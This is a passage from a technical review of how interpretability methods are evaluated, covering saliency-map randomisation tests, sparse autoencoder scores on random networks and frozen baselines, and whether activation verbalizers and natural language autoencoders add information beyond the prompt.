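Other methods can lose information about the top layers in a different way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. Some versions pass back only positive shares, and repeated multiplication by tables of positive numbers makes vectors that start in different directions point in increasingly similar ones. For example, the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (3, 1) and (1, 3), then (10, 6) and (6, 10), then (36, 28) and (28, 36). Their cosine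 similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.88 and 0.97. After many layers, the map looks much the same wherever the calculation began, so it can contain little information about the layers nearest the answer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf studied methods with modified rules of this kind in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) and proposed discarding those that do badly on the randomisation test.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) views the same methods more favourably, arguing that they carry information about the input back only through the weights of active neurons, so the map shows the part of the input that the model uses. On both accounts the map is a filtered copy of the image, but they differ on whether the filtering is related to the decision. Testing the methods on an image that contains something the network has learned to ignore can help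 settle this.

### Images with something to ignore

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made such images in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They object that in the original tests, the correct map may look like a random network's map. A good map for a network trained on MNIST should mark the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too, because the image contains nothing else. The maps would then be similar because of the task, not because of a fault in the method. Many ImageNet photographs show one centred object and could have the same effect.

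They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect used only standard tasks. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the two maps is about zero when the task is to name the digit. Yona and Greenfeld then trained a network to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On the same complete digits, this network's maps clearly differed from the random network's.

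In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another learned to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also placed pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Its guided backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and a network without the extra training marked both pictures.

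The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but the effect is large enough to see. A real edge detector would have marked the baboon every time, so the maps count against the strongest reading of Nie and colleagues' result, that guided backpropagation has nothing to do with the network's decisions. Their theorem covers random filters, but a network trained to ignore baboons may well have filters that no longer respond to them.

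Object detectors draw a box around each object in an image and name it, and they often handle scenes with several objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the original tests to them. It compares maps from trained and random detectors, and maps from detectors trained on correct and shuffled labels. If the maps are similar, it concludes that the method can't help debug the detector. Yona and Greenfeld's objection should have less force here, because a faithful map for one box ought to leave out most of the other objects in the scene. If a method marked all of them for both detectors, the objection wouldn't explain the similarity.

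### Noise gets the best score

A different problem concerns the measures of similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method can do well on the test by returning noise. SSIM multiplies two fractions, and the second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. The test counts low similarity as success, so a tool that ignored the network and drew random dots would come out on top. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps gradient methods to do well.

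Their other main objection is that cascading randomisation leaves more of the network intact than it seems to. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, part of the signal also bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores before and after were clearly correlated.

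Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of neurons are the same size and connect to the next neuron through random weights, but one group's activations are at least five times as large as the other's. The paper proves that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more. The map should therefore keep marking the same regions.

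Binder and colleagues also ran a test that alters the image instead of the network. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest scores in each map with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This order is the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

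This shows that guided backpropagation marks pixels that matter. It is weaker evidence that the map depends on the network, because blurring the main object in a photograph should worsen the performance of almost any accurate classifier. An edge detector would have been a useful control, since it might also have scored well.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, try to fix these problems with two new versions of the weight test. The first randomises from the bottom layer up and averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing networks, which removes much of the noise. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then looked considerably more alike before and after randomisation, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about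 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore accounts for some of the original differences between methods, but most of the gap remains.

The second version does not compare the maps with each other at all. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates their entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy when the network becomes fully random:

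$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat e$ is the map for the random one. A tool that always returns noise scores low on this formula because its entropy is about the same for both networks. But the formula adds an assumption that a faithful map should become more disordered when the network does.

On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad. But the rankings varied considerably between networks and datasets, and in some cases Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below random noise. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the new versions of the test came first in all 16 comparisons, often narrowly, and no test scored above 0.74.

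The maps from all the methods they tested changed to some degree when the weights did, so guided backpropagation passes if a map only has to change. Binder and colleagues think the test can show only whether a map changes.

None of these critics disputes that a map should depend on the network it explains. The conclusion about guided backpropagation is now narrower. Its map does little to distinguish a trained network from a random one for an ordinary photograph of one object, but different training can change the map a great deal when the picture contains something else. Gradient maps still pass the randomisation test, though some of the change in them is noise. The ranking of methods is the weakest part of the original results because it depends on the measure of similarity, the direction of randomisation and the images.

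Researchers still use the test, with varying attention to these problems. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. It randomises a network's last three layers and finds that SplitLRP maps hardly change, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. Some similarity is reasonable because the lower layers are intact, but maps this stable can't show what the last three layers do. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps, so pure noise would get an almost perfect score.

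### What a pass rules out

Nobody who uses a classifier suspects that its weights are random, because a random classifier would get nearly everything wrong. The engineer with the photograph of a dog in the snow wants to know whether their trained network uses the dog or the snow. Suppose the map lands on the dog in 90% of networks that use the dog, 80% of networks that use the snow, and only 10% of random networks. The method passes the weight test easily, and the map's likelihood ratio for the dog network over a random one is 9. Its likelihood ratio for the dog over the snow is still 1.125. If the engineer starts with a 0.1% chance that the network is random and splits the rest evenly, the probability that it uses the dog rises to 53%, the same as if the random network had not been considered.

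A failure is more informative, but it also has limits. It shows that the map can't separate this trained network from a random one on these images. The map probably can't separate two trained networks either, although Yona and Greenfeld's digits and shapes are an exception. Their experiment comes much closer to the engineer's question than the original tests do, because its two networks are both accurate and differ only in what they use.

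*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing findings with those from a random network, but calls correcting this kind of error "a low bar". It also suggests comparisons with other networks that are easy to build, such as one partway through training or one with a single block of layers reset. These are closer rivals than a fully random network, but they may still not cover the rival hypothesis that worries the engineer.

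### A method designed to pass

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) tried to fix gradient times input. They noticed that for a picture of a 3, the digit was visible in the maps for every class, including "7" and "5". Their method computes a map for each class and compares the maps pixel by pixel. It keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero.

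In a random network, each class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score. With 1,000 classes, the chosen class gives the highest score to only about one pixel in a thousand, so the map is nearly blank. Gupta and Arora found that randomising any single layer of an ImageNet network also made the map almost blank.

A trained network keeps more of its map because the predicted class has a higher total score to spread over the pixels it competes for. The pixel scores in a gradient-times-input map add up, at least roughly, to the class score, which was typically two to four times as high for the predicted class as for the others. Gupta and Arora also expect less competition than the random case suggests, because each class concentrates its score on a fraction of the pixels. If each class independently uses 20% of the pixels, two classes compete for only 4% of the image.

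The competition is justified apart from the test because it removes pixels that support another class more strongly. But passing the test is weak evidence that the remaining pixels are the right ones. The map goes blank on a random network because no class stands out there, and a much cruder method could pass for the same reason. For example, a tool could run an edge detector and display the result only if the network is more than 50% confident in its answer. On a random network with 1,000 classes, the confidence would normally be far lower, so the map would be blank and the tool would pass the weight test. Yet on every photograph that two trained networks both classified confidently, it would return the same map for both.

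## Sparse autoencoder scores that random baselines nearly match

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a language model can have tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read, so researchers usually judge it by average scores. To find out what these scores are evidence of, some have borrowed the random baseline that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. Some randomise the network and train an SAE on it as usual, which tests whether the scores depend on what the network learned. Others keep the trained network but fix part of the SAE at random values, which tests whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned.

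### The SAE objective

In the basic design, training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, where $h$ is a list of activations, $z$ is the SAE's sparse code for it and $\hat h$ is the copy rebuilt from that code:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

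The objective has no term for meaning or for how the network uses its activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory copy every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, which would make it little more than a list of everything the network had processed. Researchers often report the quality of the copy as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than always using the average activation.

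### How researchers score a label

After a language model writes a label for a feature, a model uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new passages. In detection scoring, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's real activity.

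Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. Karvonen and colleagues use 14 passages for each label, ten random and four that activate the feature. A model that always answered "inactive" would be correct on about 71% of them, provided the feature was inactive in all ten random passages.

A high score is good evidence that the label predicts when the feature is active. People often also conclude that the network has learned the labelled concept, which is a separate claim.

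### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that further claim on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. (Transformers are the standard design for language models.) They compared four variants:

- the trained network
- the same network before any training
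- a network with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained table
- a network with random weights that kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token

In the control, the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so the same word became different numbers each time it appeared.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. On the largest network, the fuzzing results for the trained and random variants overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The test can therefore produce low scores, but randomising the network's weights wasn't enough to cause them. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. The pattern held for several sizes of SAE and, on two of the networks, with ten times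 as much training text.

Heap and colleagues also trained crude SAEs on the billion-weight network. These had 2 features for each entry in the activations instead of the usual 64, with 4 active at a time instead of 32. They explained clearly less variance, but their labels scored about as well. The label score does help identify some bad SAEs, since it fell sharply in later layers for SAEs trained on only a million tokens.

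One feature from the untrained network shows how such scores arise. Its label describes the word "papers" in contexts such as academic papers and court documents. The examples that activate it most strongly concern abrasive papers, a proofreading service and the documents a driver should carry. The feature responds to the token "papers" regardless of the word's meaning. An untrained network can support such a feature because the token always has the same input embedding.

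Random layers can preserve this kind of structure. Suppose the activations are a sparse mixture, $h = Dz$ plus a little noise, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random table $W$ gives

$$Wh=(WD)z+\text{noise}$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still find it. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may also add sparsity. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

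If labels score equally well on a trained network and a random one, a high score has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between "the network learned this" and "the text already contained it". A defender of SAEs can reasonably reply that the feature for "papers" is real and that the SAE correctly found it, but this doesn't show that the network learned the feature. The reply resembles Yona and Greenfeld's objection that a random network's saliency map may mark a digit because the image contains nothing else.

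That ratio depends on the model and the data. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap on their smallest network than on their largest. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because rare words often correspond to particular concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. A ratio measured on a small model therefore may not hold for a large one.

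### Features that respond to more than one token

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. It asks how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

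In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. But the noise control had the highest entropy because its features responded to tokens haphazardly, so high entropy alone is weak evidence that features are abstract.

The label score and the entropy are more informative together than separately. In random networks, features with a wide spread tended to have poor labels, while the trained network also had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their labels well. As an invented example, suppose 60% of features have good labels in both networks, but 15% in the trained network and 1% in the random one have both a good label and a wide spread. Good labels alone then don't distinguish the networks, but features with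 both properties are 15 times as common in the trained one. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and spread is only a rough stand-in for abstraction, since a feature for "fest", "Fest" and "FEST" covers three tokens without being abstract.

### Other scores on a random network

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Pythia model with a billion weights, using more kinds of score. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of the trained network and on the same layer before training. The trained network's label scores were only slightly higher. They suggest that their results may differ from Heap and colleagues' partly because they used detection instead of fuzzing, although that study also found similar detection scores for trained and random networks.

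The trained network was clearly ahead on three other measures, including sparse probing and a score based on KL divergence. Sparse probing picks the feature whose activity differs most between, for example, biographies of nurses and of other people, and tests how well that feature alone identifies the nurses. The KL divergence score measures how much of the damage from deleting a layer's activations is avoided by replacing them with the SAE's copy instead.

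The third, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. Researchers silence the features most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained directly on professions reaches 90%, the score is the 20-point gain divided by the 30-point gap, or 0.67.

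The random network scored higher than the trained network on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP measures whether silencing the features most relevant to one class reduces the accuracy of that class's probe more than the accuracy of other classes' probes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across networks, because probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy. But a lower starting accuracy leaves less to lose, so it isn't obvious why it would raise the random network's score.

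A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), gives a stronger reason to distrust the result. Chanin tracked these measures while SAEs were training. When the tests silenced 500 features, both TPP and SCR got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either measure. That advice equally weakens the evidence from the random network's win on TPP and the trained network's win on SCR.

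Sparse probing remains the best evidence that SAE scores can reflect what a network learned. Chanin found it more reliable, especially with 113 datasets instead of 5. The trained network scores higher partly because its activations are easier to read even without an SAE, so its lead is better evidence about the network than about the SAE.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE itself. They began with artificial data built from directions they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. Some directions appeared in about 6% of the samples and others in only a few per million. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right number active at a time, which researchers can't ensure for a real network.

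Three of the four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71 but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. A direction counted as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Rare directions contribute so little to the total error that an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct its input well. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

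The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, it recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3. So not all SAEs fail this way. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the simplicity of the artificial data, but TopK also came first on a second artificial dataset with correlated features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) likewise found that a trained TopK SAE's directions were a much better starting point than random directions for recovering known features, with initial match scores of 0.87 and 0.30 respectively.

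Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. An SAE's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each active feature adds to the SAE's copy of the activation. They built three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction change as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. The frozen encoder keeps the encoder's directions random but learns its thresholds and the decoder.

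The comparison used label scores, sparse probing and causal editing. The editing test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. The score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts alone. In the main results, the baselines scored 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

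These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The results for BatchTopK on the model's twelfth layer were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

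The frozen decoder in this table also had some advantage, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the overall pattern of variation in real activations.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of a larger model, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 on this kind of probing, or 0.016 on label scores. Those thresholds come from another SAE and slightly different tests, but they suggest that a probing gap of 0.03 between single runs is hard to interpret.

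Some of the ties on editing are also uninformative because no method did much better than an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit would score about 0.5, since it would fail to move Paris but leave every other fact alone. On the later Gemma layer, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't tell good SAEs from bad ones there.

### What the frozen SAEs can still learn

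A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the random starting point, but it leaves considerable freedom. If $r$ is the starting direction and $d$ is the final one, both of length 1, then at the limit

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the learned part of $d$ has a length of 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted distance of any of their 73,728 random starting points, which for practical purposes rules out a close match. But $u$ could still align almost exactly with the true direction, giving $d$ a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot about the true directions without matching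 them.

They also tried stricter limits. At a similarity of 0.95, the free part has a length of 0.31. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance doesn't require as much freedom as the original limit allowed. But editing dropped to 0.55–0.56 when the decoder was completely frozen, which suggests that even a small free part is useful.

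The encoder is a bigger problem for the comparison of labels. Label scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls. In both baselines that restrict the decoder, the encoder learns freely, so features can become active in meaningful patterns even if their directions stay near random. Only the baseline with a frozen encoder tests whether random patterns of activity can get good labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

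The frozen decoders still matter for claims about directions. Researchers often add a feature's direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour, and may take a good label as evidence that they have the right direction. A soft-frozen SAE had almost the same label scores even though its directions can't closely match the network's own. This evidence fits Korznikov and colleagues' description of their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

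### Wrong labels and repeated training

*SAE-Audit*, from later in 2026, separates SAE features from random directions more clearly by testing each feature on passages written for a different feature's label. SAE features scored 2 to 4% on these passages, while random directions and the network's own neurons scored 36 to 66%. Passages written to fit each feature's own label did not separate the three well, because neurons and random directions are active on almost any text.

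The rate at which a feature passes the test with the wrong label gives the missing denominator of the likelihood ratio. Even if a feature always passed with its own label, the ratio favouring that label over another feature's could be at most about 2.8 for the neurons and random directions, while for the SAE features it could reach 25 to 50. These random directions are an easier baseline to beat than the frozen SAEs, though, because nothing keeps them from being active most of the time.

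Another useful check is to retrain an SAE from a different random start and see whether the same features recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. They warn that a feature can look interpretable and still fail to recur.

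Recurrence also bears on Korznikov and colleagues' explanation for their results. They suspect that ordinary SAEs rely mostly on directions that stay near their random starting points. If two soft-frozen SAEs started from unrelated directions and learned exactly the same $u$, the resulting features would have a cosine similarity of about 0.36, far below 0.7. The high recurrence in GPT-2 is therefore strong evidence that many of its features moved well away from their starting points. It is weaker evidence about Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, which had more than four times as many features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched one in a second SAE when each SAE had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when each had 32,768.

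Gerasimov and colleagues also checked whether the recurring features mattered to the network. They removed features from the SAE's copy of the activations, put the copy back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing features that recurred in nearly every run worsened its predictions much more than removing four times as many that almost never recurred. They removed more from the second group to compensate for those features being active less often. Labels for the features that rarely recurred were also more likely to describe word fragments or punctuation.

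*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting both how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how many of its features recur across runs. An average recurrence rate is not enough for someone relying on a particular feature, because features in GPT-2 tended to recur either nearly always or almost never. A feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided that region differently.

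## Whether descriptions of activations add to what the prompt shows

An activation verbalizer describes a model's activations in whole sentences instead of labelling features. Many of these sentences are easy to check because they are about the prompt that produced the activations. But a reader who can check a sentence against the prompt could often have written it from the prompt alone.

Suppose a user tells a language model that their doctor told them to avoid salt, then asks for a soup recipe. An engineer wants to know whether the model considered the warning when choosing the soup. The verbalizer returns "the user has a health problem". If the model considered the warning, this output might appear 90% of the time. If the model ignored it and picked a popular soup, its activations would probably still encode the prompt's words, so the output might appear 85% of the time. The likelihood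 ratio is about 1.06, so an engineer who has read the prompt learns almost nothing from the description, even though it is true.

### Verbalizers compared with a reader of the prompt

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To see whether verbalizers convey any, they reran a common test. The model under study (the target) reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer receives the target's activations and a question about the country's currency. The answer "dollar" does not by itself show that the target recalled the dollar while reading and that the verbalizer found it in the activations.

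Li and colleagues then gave a model the text and the question but no activations. Across six kinds of fact, this text-only baseline averaged 0.64 on Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights. LIT, the verbalizer trained on questions, averaged the same, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, which is the same size, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes came last even though it makes one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and counts as correct if any attempt contains the answer.

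A verbalizer could therefore score this well by picking up the words "United States" from the activations and supplying the dollar from its own knowledge. The equal scores mean that a right answer is about as probable in that case as if it had read the dollar from the activations, so the test can't show which happened.

The less interesting account holds only if the activations preserve the prompt fairly well. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. With the activations for every token, the average score was again 0.64. With a single activation, the rebuilt text was less accurate but still good enough to match Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) cite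 this kind of text inversion as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

To tell the two accounts apart, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned and the verbalizer hadn't. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. In one version, the attributes suited the names, and the verbalizer LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, even though the target had learned the latter. In a third version, which used made-up names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on every attribute.

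The researchers also reversed the gap in knowledge by teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer and giving it activations from a target that had never seen them. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 0.27 over the six attributes. When both models knew the facts, it averaged 0.24. A correct answer from LIT was therefore about 0.9 times as likely when the target knew the fact as when it didn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. This figure is rough because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guesses would often be right, but it gives no sign that the answers depended on the target's knowledge.

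These models were small, and LIT learned from a single set of questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles more broadly and tested them on information that was not in the input text. This is a better test because the text alone does not supply the answers.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training a verbalizer on questions requires questions with known answers, and researchers seldom know what an activation contains. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this by scoring a description on how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. One round of training works like this:

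1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the same layer, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation.
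4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and adjusts the verbalizer to favour descriptions that led to a close match.

The quantity to reduce is the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2$$

which is the first term of the SAE objective, with English text taking the place of the sparse code.

An unmodified copy of the target model has not been trained to read activations in place of words, so it writes nonsense about them. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads many snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both halves of the autoencoder on these summaries brings the explained variance to about 0.3 or 0.4. The main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

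Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the practice stage, the reconstructions improved while the text became gibberish.

They therefore looked for a private code between the two halves. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. Deleting a single true claim about the input text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to verify any particular claim. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

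Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims that the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 made about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing any resulting hypothesis by another method. They also warn that the verbalizer is a language model and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

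Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly measure progress with five tasks, such as inferring a user's occupation. Descriptions became more informative on these tasks during training, but the researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. The tasks can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that either one's descriptions add information beyond the prompt. The test that Li and colleagues criticised has the same weakness.

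### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction is no evidence that a description is true. They imagine a description with two clauses. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list identifies the activation, while the claim characterises it by purporting to describe its role in the model.

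The reconstructor may use only the first clause. If so, the score stays the same when the second clause is deleted or replaced with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and a false clause that moves $\hat h$ equally close raises the score just as much. A good score therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between a true account of the activation's role and a false one that leads to the same reconstruction.

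There is good evidence that this can happen. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although nearly all its claims were wrong. The false descriptions Claude wrote to start its training almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. The post also cites earlier work in which deleting the final paragraph of a description, which was about the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs hardly mattered. An autoencoder trained with only that final paragraph reached an explained variance of 0.67, against 0.70 for the full version, so most of the text that a person would read for insight added very little to the score.

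Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, tested identification more directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

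Šekrst and Geld read the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, which suggests that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the right topic. True claims help most because they tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides little evidence about claims concerning the model's beliefs or plans. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly evaluates only whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, not whether it describes the model's later computation.

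### What the steering results add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence other than reconstruction. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave a direction to add to the model's activation:

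$$h \rightarrow h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h_{\text{mouse}}-\hat h_{\text{rabbit}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{mouse}}-\hat h_{\text{rabbit}}\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When it was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

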